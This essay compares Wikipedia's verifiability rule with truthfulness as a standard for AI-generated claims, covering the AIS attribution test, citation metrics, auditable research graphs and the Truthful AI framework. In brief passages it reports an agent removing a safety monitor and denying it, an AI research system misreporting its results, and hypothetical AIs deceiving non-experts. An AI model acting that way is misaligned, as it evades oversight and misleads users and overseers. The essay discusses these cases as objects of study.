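# Verifiability rather than truth as a standard for what AI systems say

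## What Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires

Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that other people be able to check that a statement in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor's certainty that the statement is true does not count. Verifiability is one of three core content policies. The other two require neutrality and prohibit original research, which is Wikipedia's term for claims or conclusions that no reliable source has published. The rule is unrelated to the verification principle of the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, which concerns what gives a sentence meaning.

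Wikipedia's verifiability rule is now of interest beyond Wikipedia because AI systems answer factual questions on almost any subject and make up some of what they state. One remedy would be to require sources for their claims, as Wikipedia does for its editors. Another would be to require their claims to be true, with or without a source. Some people would instead accept any claim whose reasoning a reader can check. Comparing these positions requires knowing what Wikipedia's rule demands. Its best-known summary, "verifiability, not truth", misled enough people that editors removed it from the policy's main text.

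### A true claim and a false one

Suppose a footbridge opened on 9 May 1962. The engineer who built it remembers the day and has a dated photograph. The local newspaper gave the date as 2 May, and nobody has published anything else about it.

The engineer cannot add 9 May to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires a reliable source to have published information before an editor adds it, however sure the editor is. The photograph does not help while it stays in the drawer, because "published" means available to the public in some form. An editor who has never seen the bridge can write 2 May and cite the newspaper.

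That looks perverse, but the engineer may still be able to cite a published source. The policy defines publishing broadly enough to include documents in public archives and inscriptions in plain sight, such as tombstones. A plaque on the bridge, a copy of the opening programme in the county archive, or a correction in the newspaper would do. A personal website normally would not, although people can cite their own pages for uncontroversial facts about themselves. An established expert's pages can sometimes be cited for more than that, if independent publishers have already published the expert's work in the field.

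Editors do not have to keep the false date. They can agree to omit a sourced claim, and Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false*, which contributors wrote to explain the policy, advises that even five sources repeating an error do not justify printing it. Editors who find the engineer convincing can shorten the date to "1962". They may therefore omit a claim because of a well-founded doubt, but may not add one based on unpublished knowledge. The policy's notes cite a 2006 mailing-list message on this point from Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, headed "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". In it he complained about editors who tagged rumours when they should have deleted them.

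### The policy step by step

The broadest requirement is that everything in an article, including captions and lists, must be attributable, meaning that a reliable published source for it exists, even if the article doesn't cite one. The statement that Paris is the capital of France needs no footnote, because anyone who doubted it could quickly find a source.

Only some material needs an inline citation, which is a reference attached to a specific passage. Editors must supply one for quotations, for anything whose verifiability someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious material about people who are alive or recently dead. The requirements are more exact for articles with "Good Article" status, which editors grant after a review. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a paper that compares AI-written articles with Good Articles, reproduces the criteria, which require any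 statement open to reasonable challenge to have a citation no later than the end of its paragraph. Plot summaries and passages that summarise cited content from elsewhere in the article are exempt.

Whether a sentence needs a citation depends partly on whether anyone has challenged it. A remark about a bridge's length may sit in an article for years without a reference. If an editor then doubts it and adds the tag "citation needed", it requires a citation, and anyone may remove it if none is found.

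The cited source must also "directly support" the material, which means that the information is explicitly present in the source, so an editor can use it without doing original research. Suppose a newspaper reports that one town's bridge opened in 1962, and a history of the next town reports that its footbridge opened in 1963. An editor can give each date with its source, but can't add that the 1962 bridge was the first in the county, because neither source states that. Combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states is synthesis, which the policy on original research forbids. If editors disagree about whether a source supports a sentence, the editor relying on it should quote the relevant words to the others as a courtesy.

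The rule requires that somebody could check a source with reasonable effort, even if not every reader could do so from home. Editors may not reject a reliable source because it costs money or is available only in print at a library, and the policy allows even rare material held only in a museum's special collections. Sources in other languages are acceptable, although English Wikipedia prefers English ones when they are of equal quality.

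Under the policy, a source generally needs a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors consider the piece of writing, its author, the publication and the publisher, any of which can raise or lower its reliability. Reliability also depends on the claim. A local newspaper is a good source for the opening of a footbridge but a bad one for the effects of a drug. Academic and peer-reviewed publications are usually the most reliable sources in history, medicine and science. Wikipedia's own articles do not qualify because anyone can write them, so an editor who finds a useful fact in one has to go to the source behind it. Editors debate hard cases on a public noticeboard and keep a list of sources they have already rated.

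Whoever adds or restores material has the burden of proof, and meets that burden by providing an inline citation to a reliable source that directly supports the material. Anyone who still wants the material removed then has to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source, a source that does not support the claim, or undue emphasis. After that, everyone involved is supposed to help reach agreement.

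This arrangement means that doubters don't have to prove a statement false. Proving that a bridge did not open on a certain day can be very hard, while pointing out that a sentence has no source takes a moment. To limit abuse by careless or hostile editors, the policy says doubters should explain that they fear no source exists, consider tagging a statement before deleting it, and look for a source themselves if they think there is one. However, editors must immediately remove any contentious statement about a living person that lacks a good source.

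The more surprising a claim is, the more support it needs. According to an essay by Wikipedia contributors on verifying different types of statement, almost any source will do for a plain fact, but contentious claims need better ones. The verifiability policy itself requires multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Its warning signs include an important-sounding claim that the mainstream press has not covered, a quotation that seems out of character for the speaker, and a claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field, especially when its proponents allege a conspiracy to silence them.

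The notes to that rule refer to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why one decent source can be enough for an ordinary claim about a bridge but not for a startling claim. Suppose that one in every 10,000 startling stories that reach a newspaper is true, and that the newspaper prints every true one and, by mistake, one in a hundred of the false ones. Out of 10,000 stories, it prints one true story and about a hundred false ones, so only about 1% of the startling stories it prints are true. If a second newspaper checks separately and has the same error rate, about one true story and one false story will appear in both. With a third such newspaper, the odds that a story printed in all three is true rise to roughly a hundred to one.

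An ordinary claim is much more likely than a startling one to be true before anyone checks it. If nine in ten of the opening dates that reach the newspaper are correct, the same checking leaves about one printed date in 900 wrong, and a second source adds little. The calculation for startling stories assumes that the newspapers make their mistakes independently, and three papers that all copied one agency report provide no more evidence than the report alone.

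### Verifiable, cited and verified

People often use "verifiable", "cited" and "verified" interchangeably. A claim is verifiable if a reliable published source for it exists, cited if the article points to a source, and verified once someone has checked that source and found the claim in it. The statement about Paris is verifiable but may well be uncited. A sentence with a footnote to the wrong page of a book is cited, but readers can't verify it from that page, though another page nearby may support it.

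Wikipedia editors use different maintenance tags for statements that lack a reference and statements whose reference may not support them. "Citation needed" marks a statement with no reference, "verification needed" is a request for someone to check an existing reference, and "failed verification" means someone checked and the source did not support the text.

According to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), more than 550,000 articles on English Wikipedia contained at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. The paper treats this as a sign that the policy often goes unmet, which is fair for the tagged sentences, because a statement needs a citation once someone challenges it. But the number of tagged articles is a poor measure of how much of Wikipedia is unverifiable, because many tagged statements probably have a source that nobody has looked for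 yet, and plenty of untagged ones may have none.

Citations that don't support their claims are harder to detect, because a person or a program has to read the source. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) examines biographical articles using a large set of annotations, each recording whether a text supports a claim. About 30% of the annotated claims in the body of the articles lacked support in their publicly accessible sources. In the lead, the summary at the top of an article, about 22% of claims had no support in the body, even though editors often omit citations from the lead because they expect the body to supply them.

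Neither figure measures how many claims are false. A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and its support may be in a book the researchers could not open or a source the article never mentions. Biographies may also differ from articles on chemistry. But the study does undermine the habit of treating a footnote as proof that someone has checked the claim. Wikipedia does not require anyone to verify a citation before the text goes live. Its policy requires the editor who writes the text to supply a source and leaves the checking to anyone who chooses to do so later, so a bad citation lasts until a reader follows it.

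### Neutrality, original research and anonymous editors

Once a claim has a source, editors consider including it and use the neutrality policy to decide how much space it gets. Under that policy, they describe the views in reliable sources roughly in proportion to their prominence, and may leave out views that only a tiny minority holds. When good sources conflict, editors attribute each view by name. If a county history gave 9 May as the date for the bridge and the newspaper gave 2 May, an editor would normally report both dates and say which source gives each.

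Treating opposing views equally can mislead readers. Wikipedia's *Editors will sometimes be wrong*, another essay by contributors, quotes Wales on a lazy idea of balance in journalism, in which a reporter presents both sides and goes no further, even on whether the earth is round or flat. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to give more weight to more reliable and more prominent views. They can do this without officially declaring the flat-earth view wrong, although the article will leave few readers in doubt that it is.

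The ban on original research covers a gap left by the other two core policies. According to a history of the policies on Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, the neutrality policy came early, and editors soon found a way around it. Those who rejected a majority view gathered sources to argue that a minority view was better, and some added sources simply to promote their own opinions. Every sentence in such a passage could have an impeccable reference even though the overall argument was the editor's own and no reliable source had made it.

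The three policies together suited Wikipedia's editors because anyone can edit the site, usually under a pseudonym. If an editor claims to be a structural engineer, the others have no dependable way to check. A university department or a newsroom can settle a dispute about a bridge by deferring to the person who knows most about bridges, but Wikipedia had no one whom every editor was bound to believe. Under the verifiability rule, editors can instead argue about what a published source contains and whether it is any good, and an amateur with access to the source can take part on the same terms as a professional. The work of finding out what is true passes to third parties, who have archives, laboratories and reputations to lose.

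Readers disagreed early on about what the rule implied. In *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (History News Network, 2008), a contributor to the history blog Cliopatria described two interpretations. Some people saw in the rule a postmodern idea of truth, in which people disagree about what is true and so defer to authority. Others saw a practical concession to the kind of community Wikipedia is. The policy's content favours the practical reading. It requires sources to have a reputation for fact-checking and stranger claims to have better evidence, which would be pointless to anyone who had given up on facts.

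The concession has two drawbacks, and the footbridge example shows both. Wikipedia can repeat mistakes from reliable sources, backed by citations to respectable sources. People who know better from their own experience get no extra say, though they may be quicker to find a source that proves them right.

### The history of "verifiability, not truth"

For years the policy contained the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". In 2008, Simson Garfinkel concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that objective truth "isn't all that important, actually" on Wikipedia, and that a statement becomes fit for inclusion by having appeared in another publication. According to Pickens's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *Wikipedia's New Definition of Truth*, Garfinkel accepted that studies had found the articles remarkably accurate. He objected that the standard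 relied on the authority of what other people had written rather than on consistency, observation, common sense or first-hand experience.

Tkacz (2012) thought that Wikipedia's critics and defenders had both made the mistake of accepting the project's own account, in which the neutral point of view had replaced truth. Tkacz answered that "there is no escaping the truth of Wikipedia". Even if its policies disclaim truth, an encyclopedia presents its contents as fact, and most people who look up a bridge's date want to know when it was built, not what a newspaper printed about it.

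Within the project, the word "threshold" caused confusion. Editors who defended the sentence meant that truth alone does not get a claim in, so the engineer needs a source like everyone else. But to many readers it suggested that any claim with a source was entitled to stay, true or false. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth* explains that verifiability was necessary for inclusion but never sufficient. Editors can still exclude a sourced claim because it violates the neutrality policy, the ban on original research, or copyright, or simply because they agree that it does not improve the page. Some contributors also wanted conformity with known facts to be a separate requirement, a position the essay supports.

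Editors eventually removed the phrase from the main text. By April 2024 it survived only in a footnote, as an earlier expression of the principle. The opening of the policy stated more plainly that being sure something is true is not enough, and that a reliable source must have published it first. The engineer would have got the same answer under either wording, but the

change removed a slogan that people could quote to defend printing a known mistake.

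### Language models, hallucination and retrieval

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. This process does not require a source, so the model can produce a correct date, a wrong one, or a reference to a book that nobody wrote, all in equally smooth prose. A statement or reference that an AI system makes up is called a hallucination. Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models had reduced the problem but that it remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). A common remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use while it writes, so that the answer can include citations. A deep research agent extends this approach by searching many sources and producing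 a long report with references, similar in form to an encyclopedia article.

Retrieval gives a system sources to cite, but a Wikipedia editor might not accept them. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content automatically, identifies some systems that draw on web pages whose quality nobody has assessed and others that write new text mainly from existing Wikipedia articles, which the policy does not accept as sources. The review treats verifiability as one of the main differences between writing for Wikipedia and other kinds of automatic writing, and recommends that future methods focus on it.

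English Wikipedia adopted a guideline in March 2026 that prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, because the resulting text tends to break several core content policies. SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026) quotes the guideline, and Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* puts the vote at 40 to 2. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and, under further conditions, to translate articles from other languages. Even copyediting carries a risk, according to the guideline, because a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited source no longer supports it.

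Volunteers now find the same fault in text that models wrote from scratch. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors founded in 2023, looks for such passages and checks their references. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes one of the group's examples, from the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage there cited real sources in German and French, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different species.

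## The case for holding AI systems to sources

Readers have no good reason to take an AI system's word for anything. If the system is held to sources, they can judge whether a source supports a statement before they agree on whether the statement is true. For example, a volunteer could tell that the citation in the faulty passage on *Estola albosignata* was bad without knowing anything about beetles, by opening the French source and seeing that it described a different species.

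### Why an AI system's word is not enough

An AI system is in much the same position as a pseudonymous Wikipedia editor, whose expertise nobody can check. It answers questions about bridges, beetles and tax law in the same tone, and a good answer on one subject is weak evidence that its answer on another will be good.

Sources help readers even when an AI system is usually right, because a good average doesn't show whether a particular sentence is true. A sceptic could call the comparison with volunteers unfair, since the best models can recall far more facts than a typical volunteer and make fewer mistakes than they used to. Perhaps that justifies some trust, but the remaining errors are still hard to spot. Suppose a system gets 97% of its factual statements right and writes a report containing 200 of them. About six will be wrong, and they will read just like the other 194. If each statement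 has a source, a reader who is about to act on one can check it.

Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College who has students write Wikipedia articles, tells them that every article should be easy to "reverse engineer", meaning that anyone can work out how the editors built it from its sources. *Sources and Verifiability in the Age of AI* describes what happened when Wunsch asked ChatGPT about Michelangelo's *Dying Slave*. It gave a competent overview and a bibliography of mostly real books. When he asked it to connect its information to specific sources, it linked to assorted websites and cited none of the important books, saying that most of them were not fully readable online. A student could not have traced the overview to the scholarship, though it may well have been right.

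Wunsch also uses the rule when software flags a student's draft as probably AI-written. No detector is perfectly accurate, so he checks the citations instead of accusing the student. Almost all the flagged passages fail this check, usually because the cited page doesn't contain the information. He and the student can then discuss how to fix the text without settling who or what wrote it.

Checking sources can postpone arguments about truth. Two doctors who disagree about whether a drug works can still agree on what a trial report states. A standard of truth needs someone to decide what is true, and its supporters don't always explain who that would be. The technology writer John Siracusa wanted Wikipedia to include true statements that nobody could verify. A post on the blog *The Wikipedian* objected that he seemed to imagine a site that explored every viewpoint and then "somehow" made the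 right call. Wikipedia avoids making that call by outsourcing accuracy, as *Prospect* magazine put it, to the sources its editors cite.

### The "according to" test

Researchers needed a more exact definition of support before they could test AI systems for it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed one, "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The system must supply a statement *s* and a set of passages *P* from a larger collection, such as the web. The statement is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer", meaning an ordinary competent speaker of the language, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Whoever runs the test chooses how confident the hearer must be.

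Their main example is a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks for the name of Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old".

Nobody can test that reply as it stands, because "he" is unidentified and the age has no date. The first step is to write out its meaning in context: George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this fuller version an explicature. A reply too garbled or ambiguous to have an explicature fails at this step.

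The hearer then compares the full statement with the passage. In the example, the passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but it doesn't give his age. The hearer has to subtract 1943 from 1968, which leaves 25, and notice that his birthday had already passed by November. It is then reasonable to affirm that, according to the passage, he was 25, so the statement passes.

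The definition thus allows some inference. Wikipedia's policy on original research also makes an exception for routine calculations, such as a person's age. But even easy sums can depend on knowledge from outside the passage. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader has to add them up, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that the figures are all for the cinema versions.

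Whether a source supports a statement can also depend on when someone makes it. The passage about Harrison records his death on 29 November 2001, so it supports the sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if someone says it in 2021, but not in 2010.

Within these limits the test is strict. The instructions for the people who applied it give the example of a document stating that the New York subway opened in 1904. The answer "The subway was first opened in 1904" passes, but "The subway was first opened in late 1904" fails because the document does not give the time of year. The subway opened on 27 October 1904, so the failing answer is true but unsupported by the document, like the engineer's date for the footbridge.

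False statements can pass because raters had instructions to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, which somebody else would assess in a separate task. "The footbridge opened on 2 May 1962" would pass with the mistaken newspaper report as its source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements were factual, and they call attribution a necessary but not sufficient step towards good text.

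AIS is therefore a close technical counterpart of Wikipedia's rule, especially the requirement that a source "directly support" the text, but it does not require the source to be reliable. For example, the Harrison passage comes from Wikipedia, which Wikipedia's own editors may not cite. Applying the whole of Wikipedia's rule to an AI system would require adding a standard for sources to the "according to" test.

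### Whether people can apply the test

The argument that support is easier to settle than truth depends on people being able to agree about support. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters, none of whom had a background in linguistics. Five raters judged each item, which was an answer in a conversation, a summary of a news article, or a sentence describing a table. They first decided whether they could understand the text without seeing the source, and then whether the source supported all of it. Pairs of raters agreed about support 88–92% of the time, depending on the dataset.

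The ratings also differed, as they should, depending on whether the model had seen the source document while writing. Among the answers that raters could understand, they judged about 88% attributable when a small language model had seen the document and 22–25% when a similar model had not.

Agreement was lower between individual raters and two of the paper's authors, who had discussed each case and reached a joint verdict. They agreed on 86% of news summaries and 78% of conversational answers, and the raters tended to be more lenient. In one disputed case, the answer named John Mayer but most of the document referred only to "mayer", which left some doubt about whether they were the same person.

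These results show that people can judge whether a source supports a claim without first settling whether the claim is true, but not that they can do so without knowing the subject. The results exclude ratings of documents that raters set aside because they required expertise, such as a table of enzymes in the Krebs cycle, but a reader who wants to check a claim about enzymes can't set such documents aside.

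People do not naturally keep to their sources, either. When raters applied the same test to summaries made from journalists' own highlights of their articles, they found only 54% of the understandable ones fully attributable to the article. One summary of a football story stated that Blackpool were bottom of the league. The article did not mention this, probably because the journalist expected readers to know it. A model that learns from human writing will learn to do the same unless its developers train it not to.

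### Citation recall and precision

The "according to" test applies to one statement at a time, but an AI system's answer may have dozens of statements and citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) turns the test into two scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The paper takes the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, as a footnote acknowledges.

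Suppose an AI system writes five sentences about the footbridge and attaches six citations.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Do they fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened on 2 May 1962. | Local newspaper | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is built of steel and carries a cycle path. | Engineering journal (steel only); council leaflet (cycle path only) | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| It is 40 metres long. | Council survey | Yes | 1 of 1 |
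| It replaced a ferry that sank in 1958. | County history (mentions the ferry but no sinking); web page about another bridge | No | 0 of 2 |
| A flood closed it in 1987. | None | No | None to count |

The sources fully support three of the five sentences, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentences, so citation precision is about 67%.

The journal and the leaflet each support only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. Liu and colleagues did not want to penalise a system for gathering facts from several sources. The county history also supports part of its sentence, but it does not count because nothing supports the rest.

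A system could game either score at the expense of the other. If it attached every page on the web to every sentence, recall would be high but precision would be close to zero. Deleting every citation except the newspaper would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 20%. To discourage this, the researchers combine the scores using their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which is about 63% for the footbridge answer.

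The date in the table is wrong because the newspaper misreported it. If the system had given the correct date, 9 May, and cited the newspaper for it, both scores would have been lower.

Liu and colleagues are stricter than Wikipedia about which statements need a source. Wikipedia lets editors state the capital of France without a footnote until someone challenges it. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt only things like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. They reason that a generated statement may be wrong and that what seems obvious to one reader may not be to another. Another reason to be stricter with a chatbot is that an answer in a private chat may have only one reader, while any of thousands of editors may question an unsourced sentence on Wikipedia.

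The scores also depend on how one divides the text. Liu and colleagues count sentences, so a sentence with four correct facts and one unsupported fact fails. Scoring larger units would hide more. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making the evidence behind AI output visible, points out that a polished answer can mix well-supported claims with unsupported ones, and that a single verdict on the answer cannot separate them.

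Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers have built programs to check whether sources support claims. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which tests long AI-written analyses, lists several of these programs and uses a language model to extract each claim and compare it with the citations beside it. Such programs also make mistakes. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model*, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on one 2024 benchmark, and most of its errors involved nuanced information. Newer models should do better, but unless people check a sample of the verdicts, readers still have to trust an AI system's judgment about whether the citations support the claims.

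### A right to challenge what one reads

Sources can help people find errors, but Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney who has long studied Wikipedia, argues that they also give readers power. *Rise of the Underdog* (Ford, 2020) describes Wikipedia's verifiability policy as giving readers the right to check whether an article accurately represents a reliable source, and editors the responsibility to make that possible.

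Ford was writing about search engines and voice assistants. In 2012 Google began showing panels of facts beside its search results, many of them taken from Wikipedia. Early panels had a prominent link to Wikipedia next to each fact. Over time the links shrank, faded to grey and mostly disappeared. On Wikipedia, a reader who doubted a statement could look up its source, read the editors' arguments about it and change it. Once Google showed the same statement without a link, the reader had no sign that anyone had disputed it and no obvious way to correct it.

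When a panel displayed false information about one journalist, Google advised her to submit feedback every three or four days, from several internet addresses and under different logins, and to get other people to do the same. Ford contrasts this with Wikipedia's rules for settling disputes, which are numerous and confusing but public.

Ford applied the argument to language models in a 2023 talk, which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman reported on his blog. One example was Brian Hood, the mayor of a small city near Melbourne, who had exposed a financial fraud that ChatGPT repeatedly said he had committed. In his post, *Heather Ford*, Zuckerman summarises her point that people who don't know where information came from cannot challenge or change it. Ford sees a citation as what allows someone to dispute an earlier author, and Zuckerman was struck by how far this is from the academic idea of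 citation, which mainly gives earlier authors credit.

A requirement for sources would have helped Hood. The system would have had to cite a passage to support its claim that he committed the fraud, and an accurate report of the case would have contradicted that claim. If a publication had made the same mistake, Hood would at least have known whom to ask for a correction.

Ford's argument doesn't depend on how often AI systems are wrong. A system that made one mistake in a million statements would still owe something to the person it described as a criminal. Better models are therefore a weaker answer to this argument than to the argument from unreliability.

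Verifiability also requires more than citations. According to Ford, users need to know where a fact originates, how stable it is, how they can help improve it, and what rules govern decisions about it. A footnote in a chatbot's answer gives only the origin. A reader who follows it to a Wikipedia article can edit the article, and one who follows it to a newspaper can write to the editor, but neither can make the company behind the chatbot change its answer. Wikipedia's readers can change what it says because the site has an edit button and a public page for arguing about each article. AI companies would have to build something equivalent.

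Wikipedia's sister projects have fallen short of the principle of verifiability. Wikidata, a database of facts run by the same foundation, contains millions of statements with no reliable source. In 2015 the Wikipedia writer Andreas Kolbe found that more than half of its statements had no reference, and that it still contained hoaxes Wikipedia had removed long before. Ford concludes that the problem comes from automated extraction in general and is not unique to any one company.

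### Auditing a report claim by claim

A deep research agent can write a long report in minutes, but checking it may take a reader hours. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that once reports are easy to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Their proposed standard, Auditable Autonomous Research, would measure how easily a reviewer can check each claim using only the report, its cited sources and a structured record of how the agent got from the sources to the report. The agent fails if the reviewer has to rerun experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from computer logs.

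Their main cautionary example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers. One project aimed to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The method it tried improved accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The resulting paper still presented this as improved training efficiency. Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened, an effort comparable to doing the research themselves.

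The structured record is a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. Each point is a source with an excerpt, a step of reasoning, or a claim in the report. Each link records whether one point supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. In the Harrison example, one source point would hold the dates of his birth and the album's release, a reasoning step would hold the subtraction, and the claim would be that he was 25. The graph would show the subtraction, which the AIS definition allows but leaves the reader to reconstruct.

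Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on this graph. Suppose an agent writes a report on the footbridge with 20 claims.

*Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. If 15 of 20 claims have one, coverage is 75%. It is similar to citation recall, except that the path has to include the reasoning.

*Provenance soundness* measures whether the sources on those paths support what the report takes from them. An evaluator pairs each claim with each source cited for it and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the source implies the claim. Soundness is the share of pairs that score above a threshold, which can differ between fields. This measure is close to citation precision, and checking that the links work can't replace it. *Cited but Not Verified*, a 2026 test of 14 models, found that most links worked and led to relevant pages, but that the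 sources supported only 24–77% of claims, depending on the model.

*Contradiction transparency* is the share of real conflicts between sources that a report discloses. If the sources disagree about a bridge's opening date and its length, but the report mentions only the date conflict, the score is 50%. Recall and precision don't measure this, because a report that quoted only one side of every dispute could score 100% on both. The measure has a precedent in Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

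*Audit effort* is the average time an expert takes to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources. If an expert takes 30 minutes to verify ten sampled claims, the audit effort is three minutes per claim. Counting the steps and sources on each path would give a quick automatic estimate.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the standard with an agent that has four sources and makes three claims about whether retrieval improves the accuracy of long answers. One version of the agent goes straight from sources to claims. It scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and, because it hides two contradictions, 0 for transparency. A version that records its reasoning scores 1.0 on all three. The example is made up, so these scores illustrate the measures and are not evidence of what a real agent could achieve. The paper's figure also counts conflicts between a source and a claim, although its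 formula counts conflicts between two sources. The formula would be hard to apply, because someone would have to find every conflict in the sources to know how many the report had left out.

The standard requires that verifying a report take far less effort than generating it. Taken literally, this requirement becomes harder to meet as agents get faster. The Hyderabad raters eventually needed an average of 73 seconds to judge a short answer with the source in front of them. At that speed, one person would take about four hours to check a report with 200 claims, much longer than the agent takes to write it. It is more sensible to compare the checking time with the time a person would need to do the research from scratch.

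Readers can also save time by checking a sample. If a fifth of the 200 claims lacked support, a random 20 would include at least one unsupported claim about 99 times in 100, and checking those 20 would take around 25 minutes. Checking a sample from a report without sources would take longer, because the reader would have to research each claim independently.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary activity logs, which some engineers consider sufficient, record which documents an agent opened and which programs it ran, but not why it took a result to support a claim. They respond to concerns about cost and delay by saying that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim and that a bad report costs more to correct later. This is plausible, but they did not build and time such a system. An agent may also settle on a conclusion first and then write a tidy line of reasoning for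 it, which the graph alone would not reveal.

They also argue that larger models will not make this unnecessary, because readers need the record "even when the generated content is correct". In their view, someone who relies on a conclusion drawn from dozens of papers has to know which of them support it. Under their standard, an agent that gave the right answer but could not show where it came from would fail the audit.

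## The case for holding AI systems to truth

If a newspaper gives the wrong date for a footbridge, an AI system that faithfully cites that newspaper will repeat the error. People who would hold AI systems to truth think that sources matter because they help readers reach true beliefs, and that a standard should aim at true statements directly.

Some statements also have no published source to cite. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A rule that required a published source would have ruled out a truthful admission as well as the denial.

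*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) sets out a detailed standard of truth for AI systems. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, often made false statements, but few did much harm, because people knew not to trust it and its mistakes were rarely both believable and important. Evans and colleagues worried more about later systems that would choose statements for their effect on people. A system that sells hats might learn to produce whichever sentences lead to a sale, true or false. It could also hold millions of private conversations, whereas experts and beginners read the same Wikipedia page. The system could then tell falsehoods to customers who know little about hats and the truth to experts, so that nobody able to expose a falsehood would see it.

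### Why truthfulness and not honesty

Evans and colleagues distinguish three properties:

- A system is *truthful* if whatever it states is true.
- It is *honest* if it believes whatever it states.
- It is *undeluded* if whatever it believes is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system will give the wrong date, 2 May, if it believes the newspaper. A system that never states anything has all three properties, so developers also have to aim for useful answers.

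Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to sincerity as a standard for AI systems, though it seems harsher because speakers can control whether they are sincere but not always whether they are right. Their main reason is that people can compare a statement with the world without looking inside the system. Checking sincerity means comparing the statement with what the system believes, and it is unclear what it would mean for many AI systems to believe anything. A company that wanted its system to mislead people could also build one whose workings nobody could interpret, leaving an inspector with no beliefs to compare with its statements.

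They also think an honesty standard is too easy to get around. A company's spokesperson might repeat something that she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She would be honest, yet the company would have misled the public. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way, without any part of it stating something it did not believe. Training could also produce what they call strategic delusion. If a system is rewarded both for being honest and for stating a profitable falsehood, it can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Under a truth standard, the company would be answerable in either case if its system could clearly have avoided the false statement.

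Evans and colleagues doubt that honesty is enough, but they would still test for it where they could. Better tools for reading a model's internal states might make that easier.

Evans and colleagues deliberately keep their standard narrow. It does not forbid true statements that mislead, such as an accurate but one-sided list of facts about a hat, because they consider such a ban too vague to enforce. Users would have to protect themselves by asking questions, such as whether an independent auditor would find the conversation misleading. A false "no" would break the rule. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification. It requires systems willing to answer such questions, users who distrust any system that refuses, and auditors whose public record makes the right answer clear.

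### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every false statement, and often nobody knows which statements are false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

Whether a statement is unacceptable depends on its subject and on how confident the system sounds. A statement with a 60% chance of being true may be unacceptable if the system presents it as certain. Standards could be stricter for legal information than for television recommendations, and could rise as AI improves.

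In the footbridge example, a system that has seen only the newspaper and gives 2 May has stated a falsehood, but not a negligent one. If the engineer has given it the dated photograph and it still gives 2 May without qualification, the falsehood is probably negligent. A system that gives 9 May with no source has done nothing wrong, although a Wikipedia editor could remove the same sentence.

Responsibility falls on whoever caused the failure. This may be the developer, for building a system that does not reliably aim at truth, or the person or company using it, for instructing it to mislead. If an outside source that everyone had good reason to trust misled the system, nobody deserves a penalty. A developer who withheld information the system should have had is as responsible as if the system had known the truth.

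### How evaluators would judge a statement

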